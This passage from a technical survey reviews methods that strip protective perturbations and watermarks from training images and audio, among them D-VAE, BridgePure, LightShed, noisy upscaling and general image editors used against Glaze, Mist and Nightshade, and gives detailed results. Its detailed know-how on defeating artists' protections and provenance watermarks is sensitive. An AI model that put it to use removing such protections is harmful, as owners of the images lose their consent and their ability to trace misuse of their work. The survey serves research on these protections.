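where K is the target for the rate and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first decoder produces the reconstruction $\hat x$ from z. The second produces $\hat p$ from z plus a list of learned numbers $u_y$, one list for each class y. Its task is to predict the residual $x-\hat x$, which contains the perturbation as well as the fine detail that the reconstruction lost.

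The squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average residual for the given inputs. Averaging removes most of the detail that varies between images but keeps patterns that recur throughout a class. Yu and colleagues describe such patterns as having low class-conditional entropy, meaning that describing them takes little information beyond the class. The trainer subtracts $\hat p$ from every image, trains a new D-VAE on the result with a looser rate limit, subtracts again, and keeps the final reconstruction.

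Yu and colleagues checked that the second decoder had found the real pattern by adding its output to clean CIFAR-10 images and training networks on them. For six kinds of perturbation, these networks scored between 9.6% and 28.6% on clean test images but at least 91.3% on the originally perturbed images, so they had learned the same cue that the original perturbations contain.

Across eight perturbations of CIFAR-10, D-VAE raised average accuracy from 15.69% to 90.01%. It lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 94.57% to 93.29%, while AVATAR lowered it by five points in the same tests. On 100 ImageNet classes, D-VAE raised average accuracy over four perturbations from 4.67% to 75.00%, close to the 76.78% for unperturbed images that had also gone through D-VAE.

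Subtraction matters most for patterns shared by a class, while the final lossy reconstruction matters most for adversarial examples from a fully trained model. One round of subtraction without the reconstruction restored accuracy on coloured patches to 93.47%, but left it at 21.12% on the adversarial examples, slightly below the 25.44% without any cleaning. The full procedure reached 90.48% on those examples, so nearly all of the gain came from the reconstruction. When Yu and colleagues skipped the subtraction stage, accuracy fell to 66.76% on the patches and to 51.71% on the one-pixel shortcut, which changes a single pixel, often to its maximum value.

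Subtraction is risky when only some images are perturbed, because the second decoder produces a harmful pattern even for clean images, and subtracting it could add a reversed version of the cue. Yu and colleagues therefore use the pattern to find the perturbed images first. They add it to every image, train a network on the result, and flag the images whose original versions the network still classifies well. This flagged almost every perturbed image. But when 20% of CIFAR-10 images had coloured patches, only 47% of the flagged images were perturbed, compared with 97% when 80% had them.

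The patterns are simple enough that someone who wants to perturb data can also use D-VAE. After training on 500 perturbed images, it generated perturbations for the other 49,500 training images in CIFAR-10. Networks trained on the resulting images had an accuracy of 10.1% with error-minimising perturbations and 15.6% with the patches.

### BridgePure: learning from before-and-after pairs

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already pointed out that a trainer can make before-and-after pairs by running a public protection tool on any picture. *BridgePure* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to train a model that reverses the tool's changes. The trainer needs a small number of unprotected images similar to the protected ones. These might date from before the owner started using the tool, or be photos someone else took at a party or gallery.

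BridgePure is a diffusion bridge. An ordinary diffusion model connects clean images to pure noise, whereas a bridge connects each clean image $x_0$ to its protected version $x_T$ through a series of noisy intermediate images $x_t$. The network $s_\theta$ learns by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lambda(t)\,\big\|s_\theta(x_t,x_T,t)-\nabla_{x_t}\log q(x_t\mid x_0,x_T)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The gradient gives the direction that makes $x_t$ more probable as a point on the path between those two images, and λ(t) weights the different times. During cleaning, the network has only the protected image. It starts there and works back towards an estimate of the clean one, using the protected image as a reference at every step.

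Steering a general denoiser towards its input can restore the perturbation. BridgePure can still condition on the input because it learns which part to change from pairs of clean and perturbed images.

Wang and colleagues trained the remover on between 500 and 4,000 pairs and tested it on other images. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, where a network trained on unprotected data reaches 94.01%. The game-theoretic method in the last row treats the perturber and the trainer as players in a game.

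| Perturbation | No cleaning | D-VAE | AVATAR | BridgePure, 500 pairs | BridgePure, 4,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 23.79 | 88.75 | 88.46 | 93.64 | 93.87 |
| Error-minimising, built to resist adversarial training | 20.96 | 83.07 | 89.66 | 84.34 | 93.50 |
| Adversarial examples from a fully trained model | 9.51 | 83.22 | 90.76 | 86.81 | 92.91 |
| Autoregressive | 13.52 | 90.22 | 91.41 | 93.86 | 93.56 |
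| Coloured patches | 13.85 | 90.04 | 89.05 | 93.76 | 93.93 |
| One-pixel shortcut | 13.67 | 89.48 | 87.87 | 93.31 | 93.50 |
| DeepConfuse | 15.10 | 88.63 | 89.04 | 93.76 | 93.81 |
| Neural tangent | 12.87 | 87.88 | 88.50 | 94.07 | 93.93 |
| Game-theoretic | 12.76 | 89.80 | 88.05 | 93.70 | 93.84 |

With 500 pairs, 1% of the training set's size, accuracy came within a percentage point of the unprotected level for seven of the nine perturbations. The other two needed more pairs, and AVATAR did better on both when the remover had only 500. Adversarial examples were also the hardest for D-VAE to isolate. Their pixel patterns vary more from image to image, so a remover probably learns less of the general rule from a few hundred pairs.

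The BridgePure figures are slightly inflated because each is the best of four configurations. Wang and colleagues reported the best to show the greatest damage leaked pairs could do. A real trainer would have to choose a configuration without the clean test set, perhaps by holding back some of the unprotected images.

The older methods also rank differently in this table. D-VAE averages 87.9% and AVATAR 89.2%, whereas Yu and colleagues found D-VAE ahead by more than five points over their eight perturbations. Much of the disagreement comes from the one-pixel shortcut, on which they reported 71.62% for AVATAR. Neither method is clearly better for CIFAR-10, but D-VAE does not need clean data.

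BridgePure's advantage over general denoising was clearer on larger images. Wang and colleagues tested three perturbations on 100 ImageNet classes, where training on unprotected data gave 66.18% accuracy. With 500 pairs, BridgePure restored accuracy to between 62.76% and 65.89%, compared with 54.87% to 62.03% for DiffPure. In a face-recognition test with 100 people, 4,000 pairs brought accuracy to about 87.5% for all three perturbations, compared with 87.84% for unprotected photos.

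BridgePure's output was also closer to the original images than the protected versions were. The other purifiers in the comparison moved the images further from the originals, as Liu and Wei had found for general diffusion models.

To test whether the extra clean images explain the recovery, Wang and colleagues added 4,000 unprotected images to the protected CIFAR-100 training set. This helped less than training BridgePure on 500 pairs, so the pairs must supply information about the perturbation that clean images alone do not.

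Leaked pairs from a few classes are enough to expose those classes. With coloured patches on CIFAR-100 images and leaked pairs for only 10 or 20 classes, five pairs per class raised accuracy on those classes above the level for unprotected data. The network still relied on patches to recognise the other classes, so it may have favoured the classes it had learned properly when it saw a clean test image. The higher accuracy therefore probably doesn't mean that cleaning improved the pictures.

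The evidence on artwork is much more limited. With the consent of one artist, Wang and colleagues protected 20 paintings with Glaze or Mist and trained BridgePure on pairs made from five or ten others. An image generator fine-tuned on the protected paintings produced irregular patterns or blocks, which disappeared when the paintings were cleaned first. The published samples support this, but one artist's work cannot show how often the method would succeed.

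### LightShed: detecting, estimating and subtracting

A company that scrapes artwork may not know which pictures carry a perturbation, so *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) detects protected pictures before cleaning them. Its main target was Nightshade, which perturbs pictures of one concept, such as dogs, towards the features of another, such as cats. A generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to link the word "dog" to the features of cats. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues also tested LightShed on Glaze.

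LightShed learns from pictures processed with the public tools. Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, explain its design. An autoencoder takes in the whole picture, suppresses its subject matter, and outputs an estimate of the perturbation alone. LightShed then measures the entropy of this estimate,

$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

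where $p_k$ is the share of pixels with value k. A blank estimate has an entropy of zero, and a varied one has a higher value. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the estimate. Unprotected pictures should give an almost blank estimate, so they should stay below the threshold and remain unchanged.

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and correctly passed 100% of unprotected ones. The second figure matters just as much as the first for web scraping, where protected pictures may be rare. If one picture in 10,000 were protected, even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real detection. The perfect score on unprotected test pictures is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the false-alarm rate on the open web is zero.

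They also report that LightShed generalises across perturbation techniques, so a single model can recognise the output of several. This helps a trainer who doesn't know which tool an artist used. The claim is weaker than saying that the model works on tools it has never encountered, and detecting a new perturbation is easier than reconstructing it accurately enough to subtract. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* that general image-to-image models outperformed LightShed on Mist.

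According to the LightShed project page, Glaze and Nightshade had more than 8.8 million downloads between them, and the LightShed team shares its code on request for research only. In a University of Cambridge announcement, Foerster says the team wants artists to know they are still at risk and hopes to help develop better protection.

### Regularities in Glaze and Nightshade

D-VAE relies on patterns that recur within a labelled class. An artist's portfolio usually has no such classes, so a remover for Glaze or Nightshade has to find a different regularity. To look for one, Martin and colleagues processed nine pictures with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. They passed these and the originals, 36 images in all, through a trained LightShed model and examined its internal responses.

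The images grouped mainly by what they depicted, so the protected versions of a picture stayed close to the original. But within each group, the Nightshade version was distinguishable from the clean one, and the Glaze version overlapped with the one with both perturbations. The tool applied last largely determined the result. A small set of channels in the middle layers responded strongly to protected images across different pictures and styles, while deeper layers hardly responded. This suggests that the tools leave a recurring texture that a network can detect without recognising what the picture shows.

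Martin and colleagues also compared the frequencies in clean and protected images. The tools changed the strength of waves along the directions that were already dominant in the image. Unstructured noise would have spread across all directions and had the greatest relative effect where the image's own waves were weak. A perturbation that follows the structure of the image is partly predictable from the image, so a remover can learn to predict some of it even when no fixed pattern repeats across images.

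Applying Nightshade and then Glaze made the detectable structure stronger. Martin and colleagues conclude that both tools produce structured, low-entropy perturbations, which here means they are more regular than the pictures that carry them.

The study used only nine pictures, and LightShed's internal responses show what LightShed detects, which may not be everything that makes the perturbations effective. One of the spatial tests is also hard to interpret. It blacks out part of the clean picture and measures the average difference from the whole protected picture. Within the blacked-out part, that difference is the brightness of the protected picture, which is far larger than any faint perturbation, so the resulting map would seem to follow the picture's content whatever the perturbation looked like. The frequency analysis is better evidence because it compares complete clean and protected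 pictures.

### Access to the tool and other assumptions

D-VAE needs labels and a perturbation that recurs within each label. If the perturbation varies too much, the second decoder cannot isolate it and the trainer has to rely on lossy reconstruction, as happened with adversarial examples. Some perturbers group images by visual similarity, regardless of class, and give each group its own pattern, which D-VAE's class-based numbers do not fit. BridgePure does not use labels, and with 1,000 pairs it restored accuracy to about the unprotected level on photographs of cars and pets perturbed in this way.

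BridgePure needs access to the tool that perturbed the data, so it is far more useful against an owner's protection than against sabotage. Artists need a tool they can download, and a trainer can download it too. A saboteur has no reason to publish one. The trainer could create pairs of clean and perturbed images with published attacks, but would have to guess which attack the saboteur used. D-VAE avoids this problem for unlearnable examples because it learns directly from the perturbed data. It has little to learn from a targeted poison, because the few perturbed images do not share a class-wide pattern.

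The trainer does not always need to know which perturbation each image carries. In one test, a tool chose at random among five perturbations for each CIFAR-10 image. BridgePure learned from only 250 pairs from this mixture and restored accuracy to 93.00%. The mixture was weak protection, since networks trained on it without cleaning reached 61.60%. All five perturbations appeared among the pairs, so the test does not cover unfamiliar ones.

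If a perturbation is of a type not seen in training, a detector may miss it, or the remover may subtract the wrong pattern and leave the perturbation in place. Training on more varied examples could reduce this risk. Some removers for speech take a related approach and are trained jointly with a perturbation generator. The trainer can also retrain the remover once the tool that makes the new perturbation is public.

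Wang and colleagues suggest that providers could verify who owns a picture before protecting it, stop distributing tools for offline use, or make their output harder to reproduce. Owners could publish fewer unprotected pictures, or release decoys to spoil the trainer's pairs. Nobody has thoroughly tested these measures, and several would make protection harder for artists to use. They also come too late for pictures an artist posted unprotected years ago, since five or ten of those were enough in the test with one artist's paintings.

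## Cleaning artwork before an image generator is fine-tuned on it

Hönig and colleagues tested cleaning methods that need only software anyone can download, because someone who wants to imitate an artist may not want to collect before-and-after pairs and train a remover. They used work by ten artists and tested the protection tools Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

### What the tools disturb

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion has three main parts. An encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, its latent representation. A denoiser, guided by a caption, removes noise from such arrays, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. For fine-tuning, the trainer adds a special word for the artist to every caption. A prompt containing that word then produces a new picture in the learned style.

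Glaze and Mist target the encoder. Glaze makes a copy of the picture x in a different style T, using a style-transfer model Ω, and then looks for a perturbation δ that gives x nearly the same latent representation as the copy:

$$\min_\delta\;\|E(x+\delta)-E(\Omega(x,T))\|_2^2+\alpha\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,x)-p,\,0\big)$$

E is the encoder, and LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person. The second term penalises any visible difference beyond the budget p, and α sets the weight of that penalty. Glaze therefore sets no fixed limit on the change to each pixel. To the generator, the altered picture resembles, say, a cubist painting, so the generator learns the wrong style. Mist moves each picture's latent representation towards that of an unrelated target image, and does limit the change to each pixel.

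Anti-DreamBooth perturbs images to increase the denoiser's prediction error. Fine-tuning changes the denoiser, so a perturbation computed against a fixed one is easy to overcome. The tool therefore alternates between fine-tuning a stand-in model and adjusting the perturbations to raise that model's error.

Nightshade targets the concepts in a base model instead of one artist's style, so fine-tuning experiments on one artist's pictures don't test it.

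### IMPRESS and the reply from Glaze's developers

A perturbation that fools the encoder can leave a visible trace. If Stable Diffusion encodes and decodes an unprotected painting, the result looks much like the original. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *IMPRESS*, found that a Monet protected with Glaze came out looking noticeably different, and closer to the style that Glaze had chosen as its target. Their method searches for a nearby picture that doesn't change in this way:

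$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-D(E(x'))\|_2^2+\alpha\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x',x_p)-\Delta,\,0\big)$$

Here $x_p$ is the protected picture, x′ the cleaned one and D the decoder. The first term favours a picture that changes little when encoded and decoded, and the second keeps it visually close to $x_p$, which already looks like the original. A fuller version would also run the denoiser between encoding and decoding, but Cao and colleagues left this out because it makes the search much harder.

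The objective favours any nearby picture that the encoder and decoder reproduce well, not only the original painting, and a slightly blurred picture may be easier to reproduce than one with brushstrokes. This could explain one of the complaints that Glaze's developers make in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They ran the published code and found that it removed texture even from unprotected paintings.

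Shan and colleagues also objected that Cao and colleagues had concentrated on painters such as Monet and Van Gogh, whose styles Stable Diffusion had already learned. When Shan and colleagues tried work by two living artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim van Deun, and two historical painters of smooth surfaces, Ivan Aivazovsky and Ivan Shishkin, the imitations contained many artefacts. They also objected to the measure of success, which was whether CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, assigned an imitation to the right genre. CLIP usually classifies even a very poor cubist picture as cubist, so this measure can fail to detect damage from cleaning.

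The reply consists mostly of sample images from four artists and gives no success rates, so it shows plausible weaknesses in IMPRESS but not how common they are. Martin and colleagues describe the method's real-world impact as contested.

### Four cleaning methods on ten artists

Hönig and colleagues chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones, whose styles the base model could not imitate from their names. They protected 18 pictures by each artist with each tool, using Glaze 1.1.1 at its highest setting and limiting the perturbations from Mist and Anti-DreamBooth to 8/255. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a standard script and generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "a golden apple" and "a castle in the jungle".

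They cleaned the protected pictures in four ways:

- Gaussian noising adds a little random noise and does nothing else.
- DiffPure adds noise and removes it with Stable Diffusion XL, a newer and larger generator, guided by a caption of the picture.
- Noisy upscaling adds Gaussian noise and then runs a diffusion model made for enlarging pictures.
- IMPRESS++ adds noise and searches for a picture whose encoding is consistent, much as IMPRESS does. It also steers the fine-tuned generator away from the look of protected pictures, and it denoises the generated images.

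Five annotators compared each result with the baseline from unprotected art, once for quality and once for style. The table gives the percentage of votes for the cleaned version, averaged over both questions and all ten artists, so 50% would mean no difference.

| Cleaning method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 26.5 | 14.2 |
| Gaussian noising | 25.9 | 32.5 | 28.2 |
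| DiffPure | 28.8 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| IMPRESS++ | 30.4 | 31.6 | 34.5 |
| Noisy upscaling | 44.5 | 40.5 | 43.5 |

Noisy upscaling worked best against every tool, with a median above 40% for each. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%), so the main objection to IMPRESS does not apply to it. The trainer needs no access to the generator's internals and can upload the cleaned pictures to a commercial fine-tuning service. Cleaning took 217 seconds per picture on one graphics processor, or a little over an hour for an artist's 18 pictures.

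The scores are slightly below 50. If the ten artists are treated as a random sample, the average for Glaze is 2.8 standard errors below 50, so some of its effect probably survived. For Anti-DreamBooth and Mist, the shortfall is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

IMPRESS++ is more complicated than DiffPure and did no better overall. Against Glaze, it raised the quality score from 22.2% to 35.4% but lowered the style score from 30.8% to 27.8%. It apparently removed visible defects without recovering more of the artist's style.

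Hönig and colleagues also report a "best-of-4" score, for a trainer who tries all four methods and keeps the best result for each prompt. This score lies between 51% and 62%, which they take as evidence that imitations from protected art can match or beat those from unprotected art. But 50% is the wrong benchmark, because choosing the winner after the vote favours lucky results. If all four methods were exactly as good as the baseline, and five independent votes per method both selected the winner and determined its score, the winner would receive about 72% of the votes on average. The trainer does benefit from being able to choose, but the baseline model got only one attempt.

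### Why noise helps the upscaler and JPEG does not

Glaze's developers had already tested a similar method, which compressed images with JPEG and then upscaled them, and reported that Glaze withstood it. Hönig and colleagues replaced the JPEG step with Gaussian noise. This change matters because of how the upscaler was trained.

An upscaler adds detail that a small picture lacks, so it must distinguish faint marks that belong to the picture from those that don't. Its developers trained this one on pictures with added Gaussian noise and gave it the noise level as a second input, so it learned to remove fine irregularities when the stated noise level is high. JPEG compression leaves different damage, such as block edges, which the upscaler tends to treat as picture content and make more visible. When a protected picture has no added noise, the upscaler also treats the perturbation as content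 and keeps it.

As in DiffPure, the perturbation remains detectable under the noise. Across a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, a full-budget perturbation of 8/255 would still stand out by hundreds of standard deviations at the noise level used here (standard deviation 0.1). Noise alone therefore helped only a little, and the perturbation disappears only when the upscaler replaces it along with the noise.

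The upscaler also uses the noisy picture as a guide throughout, which helps it preserve the composition. This guidance can restore the perturbation when used with a general denoiser. The upscaler's training on noisy inputs probably reduces this risk, much as training on pairs does for BridgePure.

In their reply to the study, the developers of Glaze compare noisy upscaling to firing many small pellets at a picture and filling in the holes. It replaces original pixels as well as the perturbation, so removing more of Glaze also removes more of the artist's detail. They report that faces, textured art and high-contrast art are damaged most, while smooth styles with flat colours are easier to clean.

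Hönig and colleagues had tested for this kind of damage by applying noisy upscaling to unprotected pictures. Annotators preferred the quality of the processed version in 50% of comparisons and its style in 48.3%. The test covered two pictures from each of six artists, so it is evidence against severe damage in general but could miss a problem specific to a few styles.

### Differences between artists

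The averages hide large differences between artists. For one contemporary artist, noisy upscaling scored 21% against Glaze, 17% against Mist and 30% against Anti-DreamBooth, the lowest score for each tool. The highest score for each tool was 56% or 57%. Each figure comes from 100 votes on ten pairs of pictures, so a gap of ten points between two artists means little, but a gap of 35 or 40 is unlikely to be chance.

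Hönig and colleagues found that cleaning worked least well for artists whom the generator imitated poorly even from unprotected art. Poor imitation doesn't fully explain the low scores, because annotators might be expected to split their votes evenly if neither picture captures the style. Perhaps they vote based on small remaining defects when there is no likeness to judge.

The explanation from Glaze's developers fits some of the results. Alphonse Mucha, whose posters use large areas of flat colour, averaged 53% over the three tools, while Albrecht Dürer, known for dense, finely detailed prints, averaged about 40%. But Edward Hopper, whose paintings have smooth surfaces, also averaged about 40%, so texture can't be the only factor.

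An artist has no practical way to find out in advance which group they belong to. The tools don't report how well a particular picture is protected, and testing this would require fine-tuning a generator and trying several cleaning methods.

### Who should judge an imitation

The tool's original evaluation, in *Glaze* (2023), had 1,156 artist participants, and over 93% of the artists surveyed judged that the tool effectively protected against style imitation. Hönig and colleagues calculate that the study's figures correspond to a success rate of at most 10% on their scale, whereas they measured 26.5% for Glaze without any cleaning.

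Some of the difference comes from the fine-tuning script. Glaze's developers shared theirs, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although their paper named version 2.1. The script produced poor imitations even from unprotected pictures. On one artist's pictures, Glaze's protection held up with that script but weakened considerably with the standard one. People who perturb their images can't control which script a trainer uses, so the weaker protection is the more relevant result. Measuring the effect of cleaning also requires subtracting the effect of the standard script. Noisy upscaling added 14 points to what that script achieved by itself against Glaze, compared with 28 against Anti-DreamBooth and 29 against Mist.

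Shan and colleagues, who developed Glaze, asked artists whether an imitation succeeded. Hönig and colleagues asked online workers which of two imitations was better, arguing that a relative judgement is easier. Shan and colleagues had already warned that ordinary annotators often lack the expertise to judge imitation. This concern is serious because people who can't see the difference will vote at random, which also gives a score of 50%.

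The study had some safeguards against this. An early pilot produced answers barely better than chance, so Hönig and colleagues added a training session and control questions with known answers, and accepted only annotators who got at least 80% of the controls right. These annotators also clearly distinguished uncleaned protected pictures from the baseline, with scores as low as 14.2% for Mist, so they could see large effects. Artists might still see differences that these annotators missed after noisy upscaling, although a few artists told the team that its imitations of their style had worked.

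### Later versions of the tools

After the main study, Hönig and colleagues tried noisy upscaling on Glaze 2.0 and Mist v2, using work by a contemporary artist who draws in a cartoon style. Both versions added more visible perturbations than their predecessors, but noisy upscaling still allowed close imitations. The tests are independent but cover only one artist, whose smooth style is the kind Glaze's developers consider easiest to clean.

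Glaze's developers confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant effect on the first version of Glaze and some effect on version 2.0. They then released version 2.1 with changes aimed at the method. They tested it first against their own implementation of noisy upscaling, and later against code from Hönig and colleagues, which produced better pictures than theirs. They report stronger protection than before, with results that vary considerably between artists. Their evidence is a set of sample pictures covering detailed photographs, textured art and smooth art. The pictures show that version 2.1 can resist the method in some cases, but the developers give no success rate to compare with the earlier 40.5%.

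The Glaze website says adding noise, compressing or resizing a picture does not break the protection. This roughly agrees with the independent results for noise alone, which rose by only six points. The website also says Glaze does little to protect styles the base model has already learned, such as Van Gogh's. It lists IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as the two known attacks, although LightShed and BridgePure have also been tested on Glaze.

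The two teams disagree about whether Glaze still helps artists. Its developers compare it to antivirus software, which is useful even though it needs constant updates, and expect artists to process their pictures again when a new version appears. Hönig and colleagues reply that old copies may survive in archives, and that artists who trust the tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept offline. Whether the benefit outweighs these risks depends on how artists and imitators behave, which neither team measured.

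### General image editors as denoisers

Noisy upscaling needs a suitable upscaler and a separate noise step. Pleimling and colleagues instead gave protected pictures to general image-to-image models, which edit a picture according to a written instruction, with prompts such as "Denoise the image". The open models in the study encode the picture, add a chosen amount of noise to this compressed (latent) version, and denoise it under the guidance of the prompt. DiffPure is similar, but it adds noise to the picture itself and uses no prompt. The study also used the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose internal workings are not public.

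Pleimling and colleagues ran eight case studies. Four concern images later used for fine-tuning or a similar process, and the other four concern watermarks and face editing.

#### Cases about training data

SIREN is a protective perturbation designed to trace misuse, not to spoil fine-tuning. It is meant to carry over from the training pictures into the fine-tuned generator's output, so that the owner can prove what the generator learned from. Pleimling and colleagues added it to 819 Pokémon pictures, cleaned them, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on them and tested the output. Without cleaning, the detector always found the perturbation. After cleaning with FLUX, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the detector found it in 1.6% of tests, compared with 10.1% after DiffPure and 59.1% after a method designed to remove watermarks.

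Another test compared FLUX with INSIGHT on 19 Van Gogh paintings protected with Mist. INSIGHT is a specialised remover that uses a photograph of each protected picture as a guide to what people see. After fine-tuning, CLIP ranked the correct style among its top three guesses for 1.3% of generated pictures without cleaning, 48.2% with INSIGHT and 74.6% with FLUX. However, CLIP's first guess was correct for only 4.1% of the pictures generated after FLUX cleaning. The test also used a famous painter and a CLIP score, two features that Shan and colleagues had criticised in IMPRESS, so it is weak evidence about living artists.

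The remaining two cases compared general models with noisy upscaling and LightShed. They used 100 photographs of cats, protected with Mist v3 and divided into groups of five. A method called Textual Inversion learned a new word for each group without changing the generator. Participants then compared the generated cats, with three judging each pair.

Participants preferred GPT-4o's results to those of the two specialised methods in 87% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the question. On most questions, they also preferred cats generated from the photographs it had cleaned to cats generated from unprotected photographs, so GPT-4o had improved the photographs as well as cleaning them. This doesn't show that it would preserve an artist's style, because redrawing a picture could easily replace the brushwork that the trainer wants to copy.

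The comparison has other weaknesses. Training on uncleaned Mist-protected photographs produced noisier pictures than training on clean ones, but participants rated them no worse in detail, realism or resemblance to a cat, so there was little protection to remove on those measures. Noisy upscaling made the results look worse than no cleaning did. Pleimling and colleagues tuned the settings for FLUX, but they ran noisy upscaling with half the noise that Hönig and colleagues had used, and LightShed at a smaller picture size than it normally produces. Their results support using general models as a benchmark, but don't establish that specialised removers are worse for art.

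#### Model size, watermarks and face editing

The next table shows how several models performed on four kinds of protection. Only the SIREN column concerns training data. PRC and VINE are watermarks for identifying pictures, and UnGANable tries to stop software from reconstructing and editing a face. A lower percentage means cleaning worked better in the first three columns of results, but in the last column a higher percentage is better.

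| Denoiser | Parameters (billions) | SIREN coating detected | PRC watermark detected | VINE watermark detected | Faces reconstructed despite UnGANable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| DiffPure | – | 10.1 | 28.0 | 99.1 | 48.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 87.8 | 98.6 | 63.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 26.2 | 81.7 | 77.8 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 6.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 63.7 |
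| FLUX | 12 | 1.6 | 25.8 | 87.8 | 76.1 |

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that larger and more advanced models remove protections better. The smallest of the four models did worst in every column, but removal did not improve steadily with size. Stable Diffusion XL removed more of the SIREN coating and both watermarks than FLUX did, although FLUX has nearly twice as many parameters.

FLUX offered a better compromise than Stable Diffusion XL between removing the marks and preserving the picture. With more noise, it too reduced SIREN detection to zero, and its pictures stayed closer to the originals. The same was nearly true for the PRC watermark. FLUX is the larger model, but it is also newer and uses a different denoising process, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of design.

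The written prompt also made some difference. FLUX left the PRC watermark detectable in 42.0% of pictures without a prompt, compared with 25.8% with one. On the face-editing task, the success rate for Stable Diffusion 3 ranged from 63% to 78% depending on the prompt's wording. The table reports the best of eight prompt combinations for each kind of protection, which slightly favours the general models.

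VINE was the most resistant because it places its watermark in low frequencies, which denoisers tend to preserve. But much of the watermark lay along the edges of the picture, so cropping away 0.7% of the picture and resizing the rest reduced detection to 6.6%, far lower than any denoiser did.

Cropping also changed which method worked better against Tree-Ring, a watermark embedded in the noise from which a generator starts. Without cropping, the general-purpose model GPT-4o reduced detection to 68%, while the specialised remover UnMarker reduced it only to 90%. When both methods also cropped the picture by 10%, UnMarker reduced detection to 18% and GPT-4o to 56%.

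## Randomising phase and rebuilding the signal

The cleaning methods tested on artwork replace some of a picture's fine detail. A trainer who works with sound can replace almost every value in the file, because people hardly notice certain changes that alter the whole waveform. The trainer replaces the recording's phase with other values and rebuilds a waveform that sounds much like the original. This removes any part of a perturbation that depended on the old phase. Simple geometry gives the size of that part, but whether removing it helps depends on the trained model's input.

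### Magnitude and phase in a recording

A digital recording is a list of samples, often 16,000 per second for speech. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) cuts the samples into short overlapping windows and applies a Fourier transform to each, which gives the magnitude and phase of each frequency in that window. A wave's phase is the angle it has reached in its cycle when the window begins. At 16,000 samples per second, a 512-sample window lasts 32 milliseconds and its transform covers 257 frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz. With windows of this length, a new one might start every 256 samples. A spectrogram is a chart of the magnitudes over time.

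Software can rebuild the exact waveform from its magnitudes and phases. It can't do this directly from the magnitudes alone, because the same waves add up to different waveforms depending on how their peaks line up. Listeners often can't tell these waveforms apart. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens* that people have a limited ability to perceive changes in phase.

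Many speech models work from a mel spectrogram, a coarser version that imitates human hearing. It leaves out the phases, merges the frequencies into fewer bands and puts the magnitudes on a logarithmic scale. The bands get wider as frequency rises. With 80 bands up to 8,000 Hz, neighbouring bands are typically about 25 Hz apart near 100 Hz and about 240 Hz near 7,000 Hz.

### Random phase, Griffin-Lim and neural vocoders

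The crudest way to replace phase is to take one Fourier transform of the entire recording, keep its magnitudes and draw every phase at random. The magnitudes give the amount of each frequency in the recording, and the phases determine when it occurs. A click, for example, consists of waves of all frequencies whose peaks coincide at one moment, and random phases spread its energy over the whole recording. In ten seconds of sound at 16,000 samples per second, a click one sample long is spread over 160,000 samples at about 1/400 of its original height. A song treated this way becomes a steady sound without rhythm or words, so it is useless for training a music generator.

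Short windows preserve the timing to within a few hundredths of a second. But the trainer can't simply give each window random phases, because neighbouring windows overlap and describe some of the same samples. If their phases are unrelated, the waves partly cancel when the software adds the windows together. The Griffin-Lim algorithm starts from random phases and gradually makes the windows agree. *Catch Me If You Can* (2021), a paper on attacks against speech recognisers, breaks it down as follows:

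1. Give every entry in the spectrogram a random phase.
2. Combine the phases with the known magnitudes and convert the result to a waveform.
3. Compute the STFT of that waveform, which gives new magnitudes and new phases.
4. Discard the new magnitudes and keep the new phases.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In the notation of *Deep Griffin-Lim Iteration* (2019), one round is

$$X_{m+1}=P_C\big(P_A(X_m)\big)$$

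where $X_m$ holds the magnitudes and phases after m rounds. $P_A$ restores the known magnitudes and keeps the current phases, and $P_C$ converts the result to a waveform and back. *GLA-Grad++* (2025) describes this as a search for a point that two sets have in common: everything with the right magnitudes, and everything that is the STFT of an actual waveform.

The search can succeed because the magnitudes contain indirect information about phase. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025) explains that the entries of a spectrogram are not independent, because neighbouring windows share samples and the energy of each wave leaks into nearby frequencies. However, the algorithm often needs many rounds and produces low-quality audio, partly because it uses no knowledge of what speech or music normally sounds like. *Multi-Discriminator Sobolev Defense-GAN Against Adversarial Attacks for End-to-End Speech Systems*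 (2021) notes that estimated phases usually add audible noise.

A neural vocoder is a network trained on ordinary recordings to produce a waveform from a spectrogram, usually a mel spectrogram. It fills in phase and fine detail typical of its training recordings, much as a diffusion purifier fills in texture. The trainer computes the mel spectrogram of each file, runs the vocoder on it, and keeps only the vocoder's output.

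### What new phase erases and what it leaves

Consider a single wave of magnitude A in one window. A perturbation adds a wave of the same frequency with magnitude a, at an angle q to the original. Adding the two as arrows gives a new magnitude A′ and a phase shift Δφ:

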